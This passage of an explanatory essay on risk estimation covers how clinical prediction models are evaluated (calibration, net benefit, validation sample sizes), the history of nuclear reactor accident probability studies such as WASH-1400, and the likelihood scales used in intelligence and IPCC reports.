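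The ADNEX model shows how improper measures mislead. It understated risk in the validation data, so Van Calster and colleagues adjusted its probabilities to fit. Every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly) and F1 became much worse. The adjustment raised more women's predicted risk above the 10% threshold for advanced surgery, which caught more cancers but caused more false alarms. Accuracy gives the same weight to a false alarm as to a missed cancer, although a 10% threshold makes sense only if a missed cancer is much worse.

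*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of this guidance, lists four things as essential to report:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, shown separately for patients with and without the event

The levels of calibration introduced earlier call for different checks:

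| Level | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Mean | Observed events divided by expected events, or the calibration intercept |
| Weak | Calibration intercept and slope together |
| Moderate | Calibration plot with confidence intervals |
| Strong | Unachievable in practice, though separate plots for subgroups help |

The guidance favours the calibration plot because a single number may hide that a model overstates risk in one range and understates it in another. It calls the Hosmer-Lemeshow test outdated. Researchers who want to summarise the plot can use the integrated calibration index, the average gap between each person's predicted risk and the smoothed curve of observed frequencies.

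### Net benefit and decision curves

Whether doctors should use a model depends on whether it leads to better decisions, which net benefit is designed to measure. Good calibration and discrimination are not enough to establish that doctors should use it.

The calculation starts from the threshold for action. A surgeon who operates extensively whenever the risk of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The threshold therefore implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating needlessly. For a threshold t and n patients,

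net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without it. Its net benefit was

414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9) = 0.44

Extensive surgery would have scored 0.43 if given to everyone and zero if given to no one. The model's small numerical advantage over operating on everyone amounts to about 14 extra cancers treated per 1,000 women, with no increase in unnecessary surgery.

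A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. The model had a higher net benefit than both default policies throughout that range, even though it understated risk.

Miscalibration can do more damage than that. We can compare the toy network from the first section, in which 120 of 1,000 patients have clotting failure, with two miscalibrated versions of it. All three have an AUROC of 0.85.

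| Policy | Net benefit at 5% threshold | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 0.074 | −0.100 | −0.257 |
| Network (52% or 3%) | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0.058 |
| Network, halved (26% or 1.5%) | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Network, inflated (75% or 25%) | 0.074 | −0.100 | 0.058 |

Halving the predicted risks makes no difference at a threshold of 20%, because the same patients still exceed it. At 30%, no patient exceeds the threshold, so the network becomes useless. The inflated version is worse than useless at 20%, because doctors who followed it would treat everyone. A risk estimate can therefore be good enough for one decision and harmful for another, and readers can tell which only if the report states the threshold.

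### A model that ranked well and overstated risk

Something like the inflated network appeared in the HUNT study. Schjerven and colleagues applied the Framingham model, a well-known American model of high blood pressure, to Norwegians who did not have the condition in the mid-1990s. About 24% developed it over the next 11 years.

In a test group of 5,356 people, the Framingham model had an AUROC of 0.786. The best models trained on the Norwegian data reached only 0.795. But the Framingham model overstated risk, with an average gap of 11.5 percentage points between predicted risk and observed frequency. At higher thresholds its net benefit was negative, so treating nobody would have been better than following it.

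The repair is called recalibration. Its simplest form fits one constant to outcomes in the new population and adds it to everybody's log-odds, which does not change the AUROC. If the constant halves the odds, a risk of 40% becomes 25% and a risk of 10% becomes about 5%.

When Schjerven and colleagues re-estimated a single parameter, the average gap fell from 11.5 percentage points to 1.0, the Brier skill score rose from 0.08 to 0.19, and the decision curve came close to those of the best new models. Other imported models did far worse without this correction. One developed in China had an AUROC of 0.768 in the full Norwegian group, but its predicted risks were off by more than 51 percentage points on average.

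The decision curves are harder to interpret than ADNEX's because doctors have no agreed threshold for acting on a risk of future high blood pressure. Earlier studies had used thresholds from 4% to 20%. Correcting the model required only one number, but calculating it required outcomes from 11 years of follow-up. Without them, nobody could have known how far the model overstated risk in Norway.

### How many outcomes a test needs

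The traditional rule is that a validation study should include at least 100 people with the event and 100 without. Much of its support comes from a 2015 study by Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, which repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and tested six published models on them. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* recommended a minimum of 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

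Shi, Sapbamrer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures*, show how a rule requiring at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it can give false reassurance. They tested their model on 140 patients at a new hospital and argued that the 90 who had another fracture were close enough to 100 for a robust assessment. But only 50 patients had no further fracture, half the number the rule requires. At three years, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.467 (slightly worse than guessing) to 1.000 (perfect). The test still revealed serious miscalibration. The calibration slopes fell from between 0.9 and 1.19 in the development data to between 0.44 and 0.75, which means the predictions were much too extreme.

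Snell, Archer and colleagues, in *Simulation-based sample size calculations for studies externally validating a prediction model*, argue that researchers should instead make a study large enough to estimate performance with reasonable precision. Formulas for doing this come from a group led by Richard Riley, whose guidance includes *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024). Researchers decide how wide a confidence interval they can tolerate for each measure, calculate the sample size that each one needs, and take the largest. For the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), the formula is

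standard error of ln(O/E) = √[(1 − φ) ÷ (N × φ)]

where N is the number of patients and φ is the proportion who have the event. If the event is rare, 100 events give a standard error of about 0.1. Even if the model's average risk is exactly right, the 95% interval for the ratio will then run from about 0.82 to 1.22. Narrowing the interval to a total width of 0.22 takes about 425 patients if 43% of them have the event. If only 1% do, it takes about 31,600 patients, of whom 316 have the event.

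The formulas require researchers to assume values for the performance they are about to measure. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) replaces each assumed value with a range of plausible values, weighted by the existing evidence. A computer draws one set of possible true values, simulates a validation study of a given size and records how precise the results are. After thousands of repetitions, researchers can choose a size that gives, say, a 90% chance of meeting their target for precision.

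They tried this on a British model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, imagining that London wanted to test it. These are the sample sizes for each target:

| Method | AUROC | O/E ratio | Calibration slope | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley's formulas | 359 | 425 | 1,056 | 149 |
| Bayesian, 90% assurance | 399 | 522 | 1,181 | 306 |

The figures for net benefit are based on different targets, which are a narrow interval in Riley's approach and a 90% chance of correctly identifying the best policy at a 20% threshold in the Bayesian one.

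Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommended 522 patients and dropped the target for the slope, because more than doubling the sample was expected to add only 8.8% in net benefit. The smaller sample depends on excellent existing evidence, in this case the developers' data on 70,349 patients from the rest of the country. The calculation also assumes that London resembles the other regions. Where no data show how a new population might differ, they recommend structured elicitation of expert opinion and a check of how much the answer depends on it. Expert opinion is used only to plan the test, and the model is still judged on patients' outcomes.

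### Doubt about one person's risk

TRIPOD+AI requires intervals around a model's performance but not around an individual's risk. Riley and colleagues think models should also supply intervals around individual risks, as the first section described, but other researchers disagree.

The sceptics have a reasonable point about immediate decisions. Suppose a man would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. In standard decision theory, his best choice depends only on the average of the plausible risks, so it would be the same whether they ran from 4% to 7% or from 1% to 20%, if the average were the same.

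Riley and colleagues reply partly with an example in which accounting for uncertainty changes the average predicted risk. A fitted model gave one man a risk of 5.1%, which was above the threshold for a biopsy. When they refitted the model to many resampled versions of the data and averaged his predicted risks, they got 4.7%, which was below it. Such reversals should be uncommon, since they happen only when the estimate is very close to the threshold.

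Their better argument is that an interval shows how confident one can be in the decision. If 60% of the plausible risks fall below the threshold and 40% above it, another test may be worthwhile before surgery. Wide intervals also show regulators and guideline committees that a model is based on too few patients, or too few of a particular kind.

Whether to show the interval to patients is a separate dispute. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable it could have been. They thought it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about the uncertainty, but accepted that some would rather not know. Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing the interval to every patient by default. A statement such as "30 in 100 people like you will die within five years" already leaves patients unsure which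 group they will be in, and the uncertainty in the 30 would also have to be explained. This concern matters much less when the reader is a regulator.

### How well researchers comply

Compliance was poor in the 45 studies that Alghoul and colleagues reviewed. Only nine reported an explicit calibration analysis, and seven reported a decision curve or net benefit. Fifteen tested their main model on clearly separate data, which came from a later period, another hospital or independent investigators.

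These figures cover one area of surgery, and only 11 of the studies dealt with sepsis-related outcomes. The rest mostly concerned wound infections and leaks from joined bowel or the pancreas. The search also had no starting date, so some of the studies may be older than TRIPOD+AI. Still, in four in five of the studies, readers could not tell whether about 20% of patients given a 20% risk went on to have the outcome. "The clinical standard" can therefore mean what the guidelines require or what researchers usually do, which are very different. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a system for scoring how closely studies follow the guideline, which should make it possible to compare fields.

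None of the 45 studies tested prospectively whether using a model improved patients' health. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show why calibration cannot replace such a test. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients are unlikely to survive, and doctors respond by withholding intensive treatment. More of those patients die, so the predictions look accurate, even though some of them might have lived if their doctors had not consulted the model.

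## Probabilities of nuclear reactor accidents

Clinical guidelines assume that outcomes will arrive in time to test a model, but engineers estimating the probability of a nuclear meltdown in the early 1970s could not assume this. About 50 water-cooled commercial reactors were running in the United States, with a combined history of some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and none had melted its fuel. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, still estimated the probability of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

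Earlier figures were little more than guesses. A 1957 government study considered a hypothetical accident that would kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, officials polled experts and put the accident's probability at about one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. General Electric began trying in 1953 to calculate such probabilities from chains of small malfunctions. *WASH-1400*, Bartel's (2016) history of the later Reactor Safety Study, reports that the company's statisticians were unfamiliar with the reactors and its engineers with the statistics. In 1964 its staff admitted that the effort had failed.

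### From failed parts to a melted core

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the core will melt if all cooling fails. Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram to work out how that could happen.

An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and moves forward in time, branching at each safety system according to whether that system works. Analysts calculate how often a path occurs by multiplying the frequency of the first fault by the probability of each later failure, given what has already gone wrong.

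A fault tree works backward from the failure of a system to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR gates. For example, an invented cooling system with two pumps and a valve fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks. Each pump fails on 1 in 100 occasions and the valve on 1 in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail on 1 in 10,000 occasions, so the system fails on about 11 in 10,000. But if one pump failure in ten is a common-cause failure, in which a single event such as a flooded room disables both pumps, the system fails on about 21 in 10,000 occasions, although each pump is as reliable as before.

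Both diagrams are closely related to Bayesian networks. A fault tree is in effect a Bayesian network in which each gate's probability table contains only zeros and ones.

One real sequence from the study begins when a plant loses its supply of electricity from the grid, which happened about once every five years. The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators then fails with a probability of 0.00015, and in one case in five nobody restores the grid supply within about an hour. So the frequency is

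0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year

or about 1 in 170,000. The middle number depends on the first. With grid power available, the backup system fails on only 4 in 100,000 occasions, but without it some of the pumps need diesel generators, and at the plant in question two reactors shared one of the generators.

Analysts add up the probabilities of all the sequences of events that end in a melted core. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives an example total of 3.8 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or one accident every 26,316 years. That rate is for a single reactor, so a world with 400 reactors like it would have an accident about every 66 years on average.

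The calculation was useful even to people who doubted the total. In the most common type of US reactor, small pipe breaks contributed about seven times as much to the frequency of core melt as large ones. The team also found two valves in series, the first of which could fail unnoticed. If the second then broke, radioactive material could bypass the containment building. Testing the valves monthly would make this about 20 times less likely.

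Some of the inputs were based more on convention than on measurement. The team gave an earthquake of a certain strength a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging any one safety system. A core melt generally required two systems to fail. If the failures were independent, the chance of both was 1 in a million, and if they always happened together, it was 1 in 1,000. Without data to choose between these, the team took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000, and said that it might be wrong by a factor of 30 either way. The team gave no probability for sabotage, where attackers adapt to defences, because it knew of no comprehensive method for estimating one.

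The method therefore depends on data about how often parts fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that it is hard to apply to AI because engineers cannot divide a modern AI model into components with known failure rates, and the model may fail in ways the diagram omits. Their version asks assessors for probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also recommend fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks, but observe that published AI work mostly measures what models can do. A capability score is one input to a risk model, as a pump's failure rate is.

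### The published figures and the review

The team combined the melt frequencies with weather and population data to produce a risk curve, which shows the probability of exceeding each level of harm. They estimated the chance of an accident with at least 10 early deaths at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, and the chance of one with at least 1,000 at 1 in 100 million. The study gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which implies a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 for the core-melt figure.

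Most readers saw only the executive summary, which said that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people. Some officials had hoped for such comparisons from the start, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. For the worst accident it considered, the study estimated 3,300 early deaths, plus 1,500 fatal cancers a year, mostly between 10 and 40 years later, or about 45,000 fatal cancers in total.

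Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. The group could not tell whether the study's estimate of the core-melt probability was too high or too low. It was certain that the estimate's error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

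The reviewers found some flaws that could have made the risk estimates too low and others that could have made them too high. The team had too little data, had handled common-cause failures badly and had in places invented wrong statistical methods. But it had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident and had often used regulators' cautious assumptions, both of which would tend to overstate the risk. The reviewers also noted that nobody can prove that an event tree is complete. They called the report "inscrutable" because readers could not follow a calculation through it, which made proper peer review very difficult. TRIPOD+AI's requirement to report the full model addresses the same problem. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk of a core melt was far below the upper limit established by operating experience.

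On the electricity industry's side, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but conceded that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed about the uncertainty.

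The NRC accepted the findings. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the numbers to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Anyone who received the study in future would also receive the review.

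Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers but fit less well with its estimate of the overall chance of a core melt. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of any core melt by then was 2%, or nearly 10% at the upper end of the error band.

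### Reporting the doubt as well as the risk

The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, appeared in 1990 and covered five plants. The NRC used formal procedures to elicit experts' judgements where data were lacking, and appointed an international committee to review the work. NUREG-1150 reported each plant's results as a distribution, with a mean, a median, and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The ranges spanned between one and two powers of ten, according to *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the study that interprets the results. At the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, the median was around 1 in a million per reactor-year, but the 95th percentile was above 1 in 100,000. The study advised caution about any figure below 1 in 100,000, because events the analysts had left out might matter more than those they had included.

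Two of the plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, were the same two that WASH-1400 had analyzed. Their new medians were lower, though the old and new ranges overlapped. At Surry, analysts had discovered that the seals on the main coolant pumps could leak, which raised the estimated frequency of small losses of coolant to ten times that in the earlier study. The overall estimate still fell, partly because the plant had connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that each could back up the other.

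WASH-1400 had reported medians without means, and the difference is not a technicality. When doubt about a frequency spans powers of ten, the high possibilities pull the mean above the median, and it is the mean that gives the expected number of accidents. Analysts often describe such doubt with a lognormal distribution, for which

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = ln(F) ÷ 1.645

and F is the factor between the median and the 95th percentile. With a median of 1 in 20,000 and an F of 5, the mean is about 1 in 12,000. If F is really 50, the mean is about 1 in 1,200. A team that understates its uncertainty can therefore understate the expected number of accidents tenfold, even with the right median.

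Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, distinguished six levels of detail in *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996). The reactor studies illustrate most of them:

| Level | What analysts report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | That a hazard exists | Fuel can melt if cooling fails |
| 1 | The worst case | The 1957 study's upper bound on the harm from an accident |
| 2 | A plausible worst case | A design flood that combines record snow, a fast thaw and the largest rainstorm |
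| 3 | A best estimate | 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year |
| 4 | One risk curve | WASH-1400's probabilities of 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | The same curve recalculated under many sets of assumptions |

To reach level 5, analysts draw a value for every uncertain input, calculate a risk curve, and repeat this thousands of times. They then plot, for example, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the curves, so a reader can see both the chance of 100 deaths and how uncertain the analysts are about it. To compare the plant with a regulatory limit, analysts check how much of the distribution lies below the limit. If the median equals the limit, there is an even chance that the plant exceeds it.

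Level 5 expresses the experts' doubt as another probability. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that scientists often cannot justify such precise probabilities, and proposes that they instead state how confident they are in a set of probabilities. This objection is strong where the weights on the curves come only from judgement, but a regulator would still learn more from such curves than from a best estimate.

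### What a handful of accidents can show

Even a record without accidents sets a limit on the risk. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is about exp(−np). This falls to 5% when np is 3, so zero events in n trials leaves a 95% upper bound of about

3 ÷ n

Showing that an annual risk is below 1% requires about 300 unit-years without an accident. A hundred similar reactors can provide that record in three years, but for a global catastrophe it would take 300 years, because the world is the only unit.

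When Lewis and colleagues wrote, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that put the upper bound on the probability of a core melt at 1 in 100 per reactor-year, 200 times the WASH-1400 estimate of 1 in 20,000. Confirming that estimate would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt. Rasmussen's team had cited almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident affecting the public, including military reactors, as a sign that the risk was below 1 in 1,000. The rule supports only 1 in 670 from that record, and the reviewers thought naval experience was "of questionable applicability".

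Once accidents have happened, the Poisson distribution gives an interval. It describes how many events to expect when they occur independently at a steady rate. The lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the one observed would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count as low would. For five events the limits are 1.6 and 11.7. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States, and the result depends on what one counts:

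| What counts as an event | Events | Reactor-years | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt in a US water-cooled reactor | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |
| Major accident worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Reactor core lost in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| The same, plus five lesser cases | 10 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,200 to 1 in 1,100 |

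The three major accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. The lesser accidents damaged part of the fuel at early or experimental plants: Fermi 1 near Detroit, Lucens in Switzerland, Bohunice in Czechoslovakia, and Saint-Laurent in France (twice).

If the chance of a core melt were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number in the worldwide record would be one. The chance of three or more would be 8%, and of five or more 0.4%. The 0.4% overstates the evidence against the study, because the Poisson calculation treats melts as independent and a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. The United States has had one melt where the study implied 0.25, which is compatible with 1 in 20,000. The study's figure was therefore probably too low for the world's reactors, by a factor of perhaps three to five, but this evidence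 is not enough to tell whether it was too low for the plants the study described. Rasmussen's team had dismissed tidal waves as a negligible risk, and had warned against applying its figure to more than 100 plants or for longer than 5 to 10 years.

Defenders of nuclear power can fairly say that Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike any commercial reactor in the West, and that operators have fixed many of the faults behind the early accidents. Critics can reply that any technology will look safe if analysts remove each accident from the record once they know its cause. The two sides are choosing different reference classes. A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer events, so its estimate is less certain, as the wide interval in the table's first row shows.

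An exchange in 1981 concerned the same issue. In *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, Lellouche (1981) used operating experience to argue that WASH-1400's error bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much. He calculated that the uncertainty might increase by a factor of at most about four. In *Comments on "WASH-1400"*, Parry (1981) objected that this assumed every plant had the same risk, whereas part of the study's uncertainty represented real differences between plants. Lellouche conceded that the plants were probably not identical, but thought the differences might average out. He also reported newer results that raised the factor to about nine.

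More than two years after the Three Mile Island accident, Parry wrote that no water-cooled reactor had yet had a core melt. Engineers first got a camera into the damaged core in 1982, and they took several more years to establish how much of it had melted. Like clotting failure, a core melt could not be counted until someone had determined that it had happened.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents. In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and disabled much of the emergency cooling. The team had judged on general grounds that fires added little to the risk. It then estimated how close this fire had come to melting the core, and used that to put the frequency of core melts caused by fire at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a fifth of the frequency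 from all other causes. The team concluded that its judgement still held. Lewis and colleagues were not persuaded, and one fire is weak evidence for either view.

The NRC made such calculations routine after the Lewis review, in its accident sequence precursor programme. Analysts enter the failures from an actual event into the risk model and calculate the probability that they would have led to a core melt. In the loss-of-power sequence above, once a plant has lost its grid supply, the first term rises from 0.2 to 1, and the chance of a melt by this route is 0.00015 × 0.2, or 3 in 100,000. If the backup water system has also failed, only the last term is left, and the chance is 1 in 5. The programme counts an event as a precursor if the calculated probability is at least 1 in a million.

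Analysts can use precursors to check a model in two ways. First, they can test its early steps against data, because these happen often. If 100 reactors lose grid power 20 times in a year, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.12 to 0.31 per reactor-year, so one year of data can show whether an estimate of 0.2 is roughly right. Second, analysts can add up the melt probabilities of all the precursors and divide by the reactor-years to estimate the melt frequency without waiting for melts. The programme's first report, covering 1969 to 1979, estimated a few melts per 1,000 reactor-years, dozens of times the figure in WASH-1400. The industry disputed this estimate as far too high.

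The second check is only partly independent, since the probabilities for the steps that did not happen still come from a model. Analysts may also overlook a near miss on a path that nobody has thought of. Even a near miss that is recognized does little to prevent accidents if operators at similar plants don't hear about it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling too soon. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Nobody had warned its operators about the earlier incident.

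## Likelihood words and numbers in intelligence and climate reports

Military planners and intelligence analysts have mostly used words to describe likelihood to governments, whereas nuclear engineers gave regulators numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said only that it had "a fair chance of success". The general responsible for the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

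US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, now attach numerical ranges to the likelihood words in their reports.

### Two scales of likelihood

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), with some later amendments. In 2004, Congress demanded clearer statements of uncertainty, partly because of a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate used the language of confidence without explaining it.

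IPCC authors use a likelihood scale that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

| US intelligence | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
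| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Each American range starts where the previous one ends, while most of the IPCC's overlap, so anything "virtually certain" is also "likely". A 60% chance is "likely" on the American scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The IPCC prefers authors to give a numerical range, such as 90–95%, instead of a word when they have enough information.

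### Likelihood and confidence

Both institutions report the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the evidence. This confidence corresponds roughly to the epistemic uncertainty discussed in the first section.

American analysts judge confidence by the quantity and quality of their sources, the logic of the argument and how well they understand the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse the two. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, which are not probabilities.

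The rules differ most for poorly understood risks. IPCC authors should normally state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report that instead. ICD 203 has no such condition, and it tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. A panel on global AI catastrophe would therefore probably omit a probability under the IPCC's rules and give one with low confidence under ICD 203. The IPCC's approach avoids publishing poorly supported numbers, but a government that has to act anyway must then make its own estimate.

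Readers cannot tell from either set of confidence levels how far off an estimate might be. "Low confidence" in a figure of 5% could mean that the right figure is between 3% and 8%, or between 0.1% and 50%. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* also reports criticism that IPCC authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remain unclear.

*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) proposes using confidence to calculate the likelihood. The analyst starts from the base rate and moves towards their own judgement, going further if their confidence is high. With a base rate of 10% and a personal judgement of 40%, low confidence would keep the final figure close to 10%. This method is sensible for coups or elections, but it needs an accepted base rate, and there is none for AI catastrophe.

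### Scoring Canadian intelligence forecasts

Few intelligence agencies check how often their forecasts come true, but the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit made such checks possible. From March 2005 to December 2011, 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts, choosing from nine values between 0 and 10 out of 10. The finished reports expressed likelihoods only in words. In one case, the analysts estimated a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

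Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had two outside experts establish what had happened. Both experts checked the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of them. Many of the original judgements could not be scored:

| Stage | Judgements | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 3,881 | 100% |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | 60% |
| With a numerical probability | 1,943 | 50% |
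| With a clear outcome | 1,562 | 40% |
| Scored | 1,514 | 39% |

Most of the judgements lost at the first stage explained events instead of predicting them. The rest were conditional, such as "if X happens, Y is likely". Judgements were lost at the second stage because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to translate into a number. Those lost at the third stage were usually worded too loosely for anyone to say whether they had come true.

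The scored forecasts were very good. The AUROC was 0.94, and 94% of forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who always gave the base rate, for a skill score of 0.69. Counting the vaguely worded forecasts as 50% would have raised the Brier score only to 0.097.

The calibration error was mostly underconfidence, since events that the analysts thought likely happened more often than they had said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected this by replacing each probability f with

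f^a ÷ (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

where a = 2.2. This multiplies the log-odds by 2.2, so 75% becomes 92%. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The improvement would probably be smaller on new forecasts, because they chose 2.2 to fit these ones.

A base-rate score of 0.240 means that the forecast events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time, so they were not rare. Most analysts would find it easier to learn from such a record than from one in which the events never happen.

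A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 (56%) could be scored. Mandel and Barnes translated the analysts' words into numbers and again found good discrimination, good calibration and some underconfidence. Forecasts at or below 5% and at or above 95% discriminated less well than the others.

### Overconfident officials

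Other groups have done much worse. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. Most questions were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

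Participants' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have received by answering 50% to every question. A randomly chosen subset first spent about two minutes reading about earlier officials' overconfidence. This group averaged 0.274, which was better than the others' 0.291 but still worse than answering 50% throughout.

The Canadian analysts had more time, wrote their own questions, and had to defend their forecasts to managers, while the officials answered a quick survey on questions somebody else had chosen. This probably explains much of the difference in their results, although two tests of American intelligence that Friedman cites, with 199 and 99 judgements, also found calibration problems. The correction that helped the Canadians would make the officials' estimates worse, since it pushes every probability away from 50%. A team that estimates AI risk therefore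 needs its own track record, because it can't assume that another group's accuracy or correction applies to its estimates.

### What readers take the words to mean

A well-calibrated forecast is of little use if readers misunderstand it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and give a numerical probability for each likelihood word. Their answers differed markedly from the official meanings, even when they could consult the IPCC's table of definitions.

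*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the exercise with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that, overall, 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's when people saw only words, and 40% when they also saw the numbers.

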